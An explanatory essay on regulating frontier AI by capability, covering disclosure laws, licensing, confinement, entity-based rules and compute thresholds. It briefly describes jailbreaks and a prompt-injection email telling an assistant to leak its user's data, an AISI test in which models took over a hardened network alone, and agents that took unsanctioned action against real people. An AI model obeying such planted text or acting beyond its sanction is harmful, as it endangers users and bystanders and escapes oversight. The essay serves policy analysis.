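# Regulating Frontier AI by Capability: From Disclosure Rules to Research Confined to Government Facilities

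## What these plans regulate and how far they go

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, called frontier models. Capability-based rules impose duties once a model can do certain things, or once the law presumes that it can, regardless of what anyone uses it for. In some plans, these duties begin before anyone outside the company has used the model. Many other AI laws regulate only what people do with AI. The US Take It Down Act, for example, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, whichever program produced them. The mildest capability-based rules require developers to publish their safety tests. The most severe would allow the most powerful research only inside facilities controlled by a government or a group of governments.

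A law that named particular models would be out of date within months, so legislators have to describe the kind of model they mean. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. OpenAI alone has since released at least three successors to its model on that list.

### From training data to release

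Developers build a frontier model in stages, and a government can step in at each one. They first gather and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In the next stage, pre-training, a network of simple units works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths, called the model weights, are stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay for that, so the start of the training run is an attractive point to regulate.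 A government could require notice of the run, or forbid it without permission, before there are any weights to steal or misuse.

In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen material or rewards good answers, alternating this with tests until the model does what the developer wants. At this stage a government can ask for the test results, run its own tests or send in outside examiners. It can also require strong security for the weights, which are now worth stealing. But new capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and test results from before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this mismatch between test results and performance the "evaluation gap".

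A developer's own staff often use a model before its public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may let it write code on company servers or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. A released model attracts user reports, press coverage and independent researchers, but regulators learn about an internal one only what the company chooses to disclose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. California and New York have since passed laws that mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that both leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A check at this stage is at least practicable,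 because OpenAI already runs one. It described a test of GPT-6 Astra's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) that could block the model from internal use.

Developers release models in two main ways. With paid access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can filter, log or cut off use. A government can therefore act even after release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disabled two of them for every customer in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department ordered it to shut out foreign nationals. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall them afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards more easily, so a rule about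 the model itself can have little effect after release.

Open-weight models also limit what a rule aimed at closed models can achieve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models had roughly the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this figure does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps at the frontier. Still, blocking one company's release may delay the spread of its model's capabilities by only some months, unless the rule also covers the open-weight developers who follow.

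### Capabilities, triggers, thresholds and tests

A capability is something a model can do when given suitable instructions and tools, even if no one has yet given it them. One example is finding unknown security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

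A trigger is the fact that brings a model or a developer under a rule, and a threshold is the level at which the trigger takes effect. One trigger in the EU's AI Act is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. These rules use compute as a proxy for capability, an approach Sexton considers workable for now.

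A capability can itself be the trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber skills. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. The threshold describes the danger much more directly than a count of operations does, but somebody has to decide how many systems are "many" and what counts as "hardened".

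That judgement rests largely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with a named severe harm or carry it out itself. AISI published one in December 2026. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It gave each model access to the network but no login credentials for the company's systems, and set a single goal of gaining administrative control of the research division's machines. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

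The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test is therefore strong evidence that these models can carry out a long attack alone, but much weaker evidence about how they would fare against a company with an alert security team.

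### Four dangers

Most plans address some or all of the four dangers listed in Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Biological weapons are on the list because a model that speeds up drug discovery could also make it cheaper and easier to develop a dangerous virus. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still holds people back.

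Evidence about cyberattack is more direct because testers can let a model attack a real program or a simulated network and see what happens. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that systems at that time lacked the capabilities for this, though it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. AISI has since disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. That falls far short of an irrecoverable loss of control, but it is conduct of the relevant kind, and it happened in a government laboratory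 whose job is to test models.

Automated AI research, in which models build better models, is on the list mainly because it could bring on the other three dangers sooner. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI was generating about 90% of the company's internal code. This danger arises inside AI companies, so a rule that takes effect only at release would come too late.

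Not every plan covers all four. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets its threshold by cyber capabilities alone. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, includes chemical weapons and persuasive disinformation among its examples. Anthropic's list doesn't include disinformation, and the paper's examples don't include automated research.

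### Seven degrees of control

Plans for dealing with these dangers differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands.

| Degree of control | What the rule does | When the state steps in | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A developer must publish or report its safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. | Mostly around release, sometimes during internal use | Companies |
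| Mandatory testing | A developer must test its model for named dangers, or let outsiders test it. | After training, usually before release | Companies |
| Power to block a release | An authority may stop or reverse the release of a particular model. | At release or afterwards | Companies |
| Licence to train | Training a model above some threshold is illegal without permission. | Before training | Companies with a licence |
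| Government orders to private laboratories | The state uses its legal powers to direct what a company does with its models or research. | At any stage | Companies, under instruction |
| Confinement | Research above some threshold may take place only in facilities that a government or group of governments controls. | Before training | People working in those facilities |
| Prohibition | Nobody may build a named kind of system. | Before training | Nobody |

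The rows differ in both how early the state steps in and who does the research, so they do not form a single scale. A training licence and a confinement rule both take effect before a training run starts, but a licence lets the company keep working in its own buildings, while confinement would make the same work there a crime. The June 2026 order to Anthropic came only after release and left all the research with the company. An argument for earlier intervention therefore does not by itself support having the state run the research, or vice versa.

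Nationalisation, meaning government ownership of AI developers or their assets, is separate from confining research to government facilities. A state could buy a laboratory and leave its staff where they are, or admit a private company's researchers to a guarded public facility without owning any of the company.

A law can require a licence to release a model as well as to train one. A release licence is easy to confuse with a power to block release, but if the authority does nothing, a developer who needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to a power to block may go ahead.

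### How the debate began and why it sharpened

The debate took shape in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that the next generation of models might be dangerous enough to justify targeted regulation, possibly including licences. That year the investor Ian Hogarth sketched an "island", a secure facility that would be the only legal place to build the most powerful systems. In October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed the Commerce Department to collect the results of tests in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

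Disclosure laws followed in 2025, first in California and then in New York. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with the same title as his company's proposal, Amodei explains why Anthropic had backed only disclosure. He writes that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and that a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks.

He no longer thinks disclosure is enough, because of Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld it from general release but gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*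 provided outside evidence for the claim, reporting significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Sceptics thought the alarm was overdone. According to Epoch AI, a research group, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. AISI reported in May that on one of its simulated networks, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the sceptics are nonetheless right that the models are equal, a rival caught up quickly, since OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on April 23, about two weeks after Mythos Preview. One company's decision to hold a model back would then protect the public only briefly, which is a reason to want a rule that binds every developer.

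Under the order of June 2, the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models". But developers may choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The White House added a clause saying that the relevant section does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

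On June 10 Amodei went much further, asking for compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block or reverse a release, modeled on the agency that regulates aircraft. He wrote that harsher measures may follow if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

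Two days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successors to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Within ten days, the US government had disclaimed any new power to license models and used export-control law to force two of them off the market.

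## Rules keyed to capability and rules keyed to deployment

The Commerce Department's June directive named two models, but a general law needs a trigger, which can be a capability, a use or a company.

A capability-based rule depends on what a model can do or is presumed able to do. For example, a law could require tests of any model able to write working cyberattacks. A deployment-based rule, often called use-based, imposes duties once someone releases an AI system or puts it to a particular use, such as deciding who gets a loan. An entity-based rule covers a developer as a company, usually because of its size or spending, and can extend to everything the company does with AI, including how it vets its staff.

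Much of the literature instead uses the term "model-based" for rules triggered by some property of the model. In practice that property is nearly always training compute, which is used as a proxy for capability, so most of these rules are in effect capability-based.

### The EU's AI Act uses both

The deployment-based part of the AI Act relies on a list of high-risk uses, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces. These include software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates, and software that monitors students for cheating during tests. The list applies regardless of how advanced the software is. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of a public employment agency that uses a system to rank jobseekers for vacancies. Because the ranking directly affects whom caseworkers refer to employers, the Commission considers the system high-risk and says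 that the exceptions the Act allows for some listed uses do not apply.

The capability-based part of the Act covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act's explanatory *Recital 111*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as the best models improve. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants the regulated group to stay small, cites this as an existing legal definition that changes with the technology. The same recital also lets a model qualify through its reach in the European market rather than its capabilities.

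One product can fall under both parts. If an employer sorts job applicants with software that uses a systemic-risk model, the model's developer has duties because of what the model can do, while the software's supplier and the employer have duties because the software is used for hiring. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, favours a similar combination of tailored rules for frontier systems and rules on particular uses.

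### The case for regulating the model, and the reply

In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have dangerous capabilities. They chose "could" because many of the safeguards they wanted would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous. They left out narrow models, such as one built to find toxic molecules, because their makers intend or can foresee the harm, and more targeted law can deal with it.

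Their argument has three premises: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably keep people from misusing a released model, and capabilities spread quickly. A dangerous capability may therefore reach criminals or hostile governments, whom rules for banks or power stations would not cover. They conclude that regulation has to begin while the developer is still building the model. They regard rules for particular sectors as valuable but incomplete.

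The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) took the opposite view in *AI safety is not a model property*. They saw a model as a general tool, like a computer. They argued that whether its output does harm depends mostly on context the model lacks, so the main defences belong where the harm would occur.

Anderljung and colleagues based their claim that capabilities are unpredictable partly on experiments with language models. Overall error rates fell smoothly as developers added computing power and data, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, improved suddenly. They acknowledged that researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps, but the rest of their evidence does not depend on them. Nobody can test a general model on every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release by training the model further on specialized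 data, giving it tools such as a search engine, or asking it to reason step by step.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that testers will be surprised, but they think testers ask the wrong question. In their view, somebody can always misuse a model, so tests should show what attackers can now do, early enough for defenders to prepare. They also want outsiders to lead this work. Developers have a reason to avoid building the strongest possible attack with their own models, since they might then have to admit that they were knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

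An early warning is most useful before attackers have the model, and outsiders can give one at that stage only if the developer gives them access. Software companies got such a warning from Mythos Preview only because Anthropic chose to give them early access. A legal duty to give outside testers access before releasing a frontier model would be a capability-based rule. Narayanan and Kapoor do not propose such a duty, but the reasoning in their reply supports one.

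Anderljung and colleagues described ways to misuse models by getting around the safeguards that developers train into them. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email telling an AI assistant to send out its user's private data. Developers were making progress against these attacks, but it was unclear whether they could ever prevent them entirely.

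A criminal can misuse a model without tricking it, for example by asking for a polite email that mentions an urgent deadline and invites the recipient to open an attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the email itself contains nothing malicious. The danger is in the attachment, which isn't part of the model's input. A model would have to refuse to write emails at all in order to refuse every phishing email. Filters that scan incoming mail and block known malicious addresses have the information the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary questions about biology, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result.

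Anderljung and colleagues agree that harm may depend almost entirely on context that is invisible during development. They give the example of copywriting, which is useful to a company but harmful when a propagandist uses it. The two sides differ over what to do if developers cannot screen out bad uses. One response is to put society's defences elsewhere, and the other is to ask whether certain models should be on general release at all.

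Whether rules should be keyed to capability or deployment probably depends on the danger. Email filters already work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing when people still did most of the work in a cyberattack. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra worked through a hardened network alone. Context still matters, because a security firm could lawfully give a model the same instruction as an attacker when working for a client, but the model now supplies much of the skill whose scarcity used to limit attackers. For biology, the point about materials and laboratory work may still hold.

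Narayanan and Kapoor say that their reply is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and several other failures. Even within misuse they make exceptions, such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful however people use it. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, answered them in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argued that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

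Anderljung and colleagues argue that capabilities spread because using a model costs far less than creating one, and because developers publish weights, rivals reproduce results and thieves steal files. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. An open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, took about two years to appear. Anderljung and colleagues caution that these examples may not be typical and that some were harmless or beneficial.

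Both sides cite the spread of capabilities to support their position. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that a regulator must act before a model is released, because afterwards the regulator cannot reach everyone who has a copy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and conclude that society has to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence.

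If models will be available anyway, a regulator should ask how much danger a particular release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. Narayanan and Kapoor call this marginal risk. In 2024 they judged it to be low for open models that search software for flaws. That estimate is out of date or soon will be, given Mythos Preview's discoveries and how close open models are behind closed ones in cyber skills. Their method is still valid, but it can now lead to the conclusion that the marginal risk is high.

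A rule at the source mostly gives defenders more time. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the company has a fix. A few months' delay helps a lot when defenders can use it to fix software, and less when nobody knows what to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience places burdens on people too. For example, now that any video might be fake, everyone has to change how they judge what they see online.

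### Uses, conduct and private supervisors

Dean Ball, whom Persuasion describes as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, thinks the debate conflates two alternatives. One is to write rules for each use of AI, and the other is to police conduct, on the principle that fraud should be treated the same way whatever tools the fraudster used. His 2024 post *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* takes its example from the AI Act, which forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The same day, OpenAI had demonstrated a model that guessed a person's mood through a phone camera. Ball observed that anyone may lawfully guess a colleague's mood from her face, and he saw no obvious reason to forbid ChatGPT to do it.

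Ball was responding to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that rules on use sound friendlier to the market but often reach much further than rules on the technology. Ball's distinction greatly weakens this argument, since existing laws on conduct need no new list of uses. But those laws mostly apply after the harm has occurred, and to the person who caused it.

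A year later, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) still expected regulation to rely mainly on enforcement after the fact, but no longer thought it enough. He imagined AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have 10,000 cases, while the model's developer might face no consequences and have little reason to prevent the next 10,000. By contrast, rules that try to prevent harmful uses in advance can add paperwork for businesses throughout the economy, on top of the liability they already carry.

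His remedy is private supervision under public oversight. A legislature would create a commission to license private standards bodies, which would set safety and security standards and audit their member developers every year. Membership would be voluntary. A developer that joined would gain immunity from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission found a standards body negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer under that body would lose its immunity. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient supervisor.

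This scheme mainly changes who supervises developers, and a developer with little fear of lawsuits can stay out of it. The immunity also covers only misuse by others, so it offers little to a company whose most dangerous model is used only internally. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agrees with the overall vision but sees limits in how it handles transformative AI, settings that governments treat as matters of national security, and liability.

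### Why the company might be a better target

Ball had also come to doubt that it made sense to regulate "the model", since developers adjust their models almost weekly. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, built on this doubt to argue against both established approaches. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that a law on frontier AI should regulate the large companies that build it.

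Part of their case against rules keyed to models is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Rules could instead be triggered by the dangerous capability itself, but a developer could then avoid new duties by not looking for it, and the public depends heavily on developers to look. Other dangers come from what people and organizations do rather than from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal the secret of a powerful new training method, a badly vetted employee might sabotage safety-critical systems, or a company might quietly abolish the internal body meant to guard against such dangers.

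Rules on use miss a different set of dangers. If a model has learned to deceive, it learned this in training, and its users, who may be the ones it deceives, can rarely detect it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that rules on use are lighter. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services, and it defined "decision" very broadly. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

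The proposal's illustrative statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The proposal compares frontier developers to banks. American law regulates many financial institutions as firms, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, but it regulates medicines product by product, because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A frontier developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or deploying, and report big decisions as they arise. Nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a "new" model. The proposal leaves open how strict the duties should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear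 power plants face.

Such a law still depends partly on capability. The model statute covers only research that aims at wide-ranging abilities comparable to human thought or beyond it. But an official can check a company's aims and budget before an AI model exists, which is much easier than measuring what a half-trained model can do.

A company might try to evade the rules by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators are already familiar with this tactic. Banking law, for instance, has tests for companies under common control. Evasion would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

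Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities will reach developers who spend far less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model of AI progress in which returns to scale diminish, so the largest models lose some of their advantage and people with little capital may gain access to frontier capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could concentrate on a few companies because pre-training required huge amounts of scarce hardware and energy, which may no longer be the case. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that performed comparably to much larger American models with significantly less compute. A rule triggered by spending would be slow to cover such a developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good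 answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They maintain that the leading firms would still need their own rules, because some dangers would be unique to the most advanced systems.

### Four test cases

The table applies each kind of rule in its usual form: a capability-based rule that assesses one model at a time, a deployment-based rule with a list of regulated uses, and an entity-based rule with a high spending threshold.

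| Case | Capability-based | Deployment-based | Entity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak hiring model screens a million applicants | No | Yes | No |
| A developer never releases a very capable model | Yes, if duties begin before release | Only if the developer puts it to a listed use | Yes, if the developer spends enough |
| A stranger modifies an open-weight model | The original model, if capable enough | Listed uses by people whom the authorities can find | The original developer, if it spends enough |
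| Someone combines many ordinary models into a strong system | No | Only if someone puts the system to a listed use | Only if a big developer does the combining |

If the hiring model wrongly rejected one applicant in fifty, it would harm 20,000 people, and no test for dangerous capabilities would detect the problem. Tech Policy Press makes the general point with low-compute algorithms in education and government, whose purpose and setting determined the risk. Legislators can write a sensible rule for the hiring model in advance because they know its single purpose, and the EU's list explicitly includes the screening of job applications. They don't have that advantage with general models. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that the generality and adaptability of these models make them a poor regulatory target. An entity-based rule would miss the hiring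 model even if a giant company had built it, because Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems from their proposal.

These results reverse for the unreleased model, because a rule that begins at release does not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that if the developer used the model to trade on financial markets, a rule on that use could address some of the risk, but probably no list of regulated uses would include training the next model. The capability-based half of the EU's Act has the same gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those that developers use for research, development or prototyping beforehand. A law with a capability trigger must therefore also say that its duties start before release. An entity-based rule works better here because it can cover whatever the company is training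 or storing.

In the third case, a stranger downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and trains it on data about viruses. Ball notes that removing safeguards often takes very little computing power and that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them. He says it is unclear how to solve this problem. A capability-based rule can help before release. Anderljung and colleagues count a general model as frontier AI if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk in even one narrow field, so a developer might have to test such changes before publishing the weights. After release, the rule does little to restrain the stranger. A deployment-based rule would work against a hospital that adopted the modified model, but not against an anonymous criminal, and a spending trigger would not reach someone who has spent a few hundred dollars. Regulators have nearly all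 their leverage over the original developer before publication, and may have none if that developer is small or outside the government's jurisdiction.

A rule that measures models separately can miss the danger of a system that combines them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe systems that divide a task among dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel. They also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but letting them work together would be dangerous.

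One fix is to assess systems as well as models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI to include both. The European Commission acknowledges in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and other models.

The law would still have to decide who is responsible for the resulting system. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up called Monica AI built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. A start-up like this could fall far below a billion-dollar spending threshold, and the companies that supply its models may not know what it has built with them. To cover such a system, a law would have to require whoever assembles it to test it, however little they have spent.

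## How a law decides that a model is capable enough

A duty to test every AI system would cover even student projects, so legislators have to define which systems are capable enough to regulate. They can use four main triggers: the compute used to train the model, its test results, its developer's revenue or spending, and how close it is to the best current models. Each trigger can miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones.

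| Trigger | What it measures | Who can check it | Dangerous models it misses | Harmless models it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | The developer, or an inspector with access to its records | Efficient models, and models that gain skill from extra computation during use | Large models that turned out weak |
| Test results | What the model did in a trial | Anyone with access to both the model and the test | Models whose skill the testers failed to bring out | Models that pass a test but would fail at the real task |
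| Revenue or spending | The size of the company | Auditors and tax authorities | Cheap models from small developers | Weak models from rich companies |
| Distance from the best | A model's place on a common scale | Independent testers, once a model is public | Dangerous models that others have overtaken | The leading models, if even those are safe |

### Counting operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. For the networks behind today's language models, researchers use a rule of thumb:

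C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the individual weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It does about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. If a model uses only part of its network for any one token, N counts only that part.

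Take a model with 200 billion parameters. Leading models in early 2025 seemed to learn from about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The estimate is then:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This much training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York. A model trained on the same amount of text would cross the EU threshold at about 110 billion parameters and the state threshold at about 1.1 trillion.

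*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists this predictability as one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, because developers learn early whether a rule will apply to them. It also describes compute as easy to measure and verify, though that is true mostly for the developer. Laboratories usually keep their figures secret from competitors, so a regulator needs the right to see their records to get more than an outsider's estimate.

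The formula covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, every attempt the model makes uses computation that D does not account for. The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* doubted that this wording would cover the source of newer models' abilities unless it was read very broadly. California's 2025 disclosure law, SB 53, expressly counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

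None of these thresholds covers computation at the time of use. A system can try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer, or reason at length before replying. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the system does more computation during use. These numbers are illustrative, but such a model would fall below the EU's threshold by a factor of ten. Ansari also lists ways to stay under a threshold during development, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

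Ranking models by compute can also put a weaker model above a stronger one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A threshold set between the two would have imposed duties on GPT-4.5 but not on GPT-5, which was clearly the better model.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

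As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability. The models just below a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable every year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the speed of this change. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then compared models within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so the comparison shows how much extra compute alone raises capability. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

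Suppose training a model to a given capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the compute required falls by a factor of six each year. After t years, it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ FLOP. This reaches 10²⁵ when 6ᵗ = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 6, or about 1.29 years (15 months). A model that just meets California's threshold today could by then have an equally capable successor below the EU's.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and at fiftyfold the same slide would take seven months. Much of the spread comes from the LLaMA 3.1 family, which implies about twentyfold and which they consider suspect. The other two families imply fourfold and fivefold, or 20 and 17 months. An older estimate of threefold, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses, gives 25 months. If a legislature needs two years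 to amend a threshold, the threshold will be badly out of date before the amendment passes, except at the bottom of the range.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

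So a rule that relied on 10²⁶ alone would have missed most of one leading developer's models for 2026, though perhaps not the ones that worried governments most. McCandlish said that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June, and that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believed it trained more efficiently. If the sixfold rate holds, the lower threshold would cover no more in September 2027 than the old one did about 15 months earlier, in June 2026.

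OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pre-training loss, which does reflect improvements in pre-training methods. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training, so a lower loss is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains the plan, under which laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

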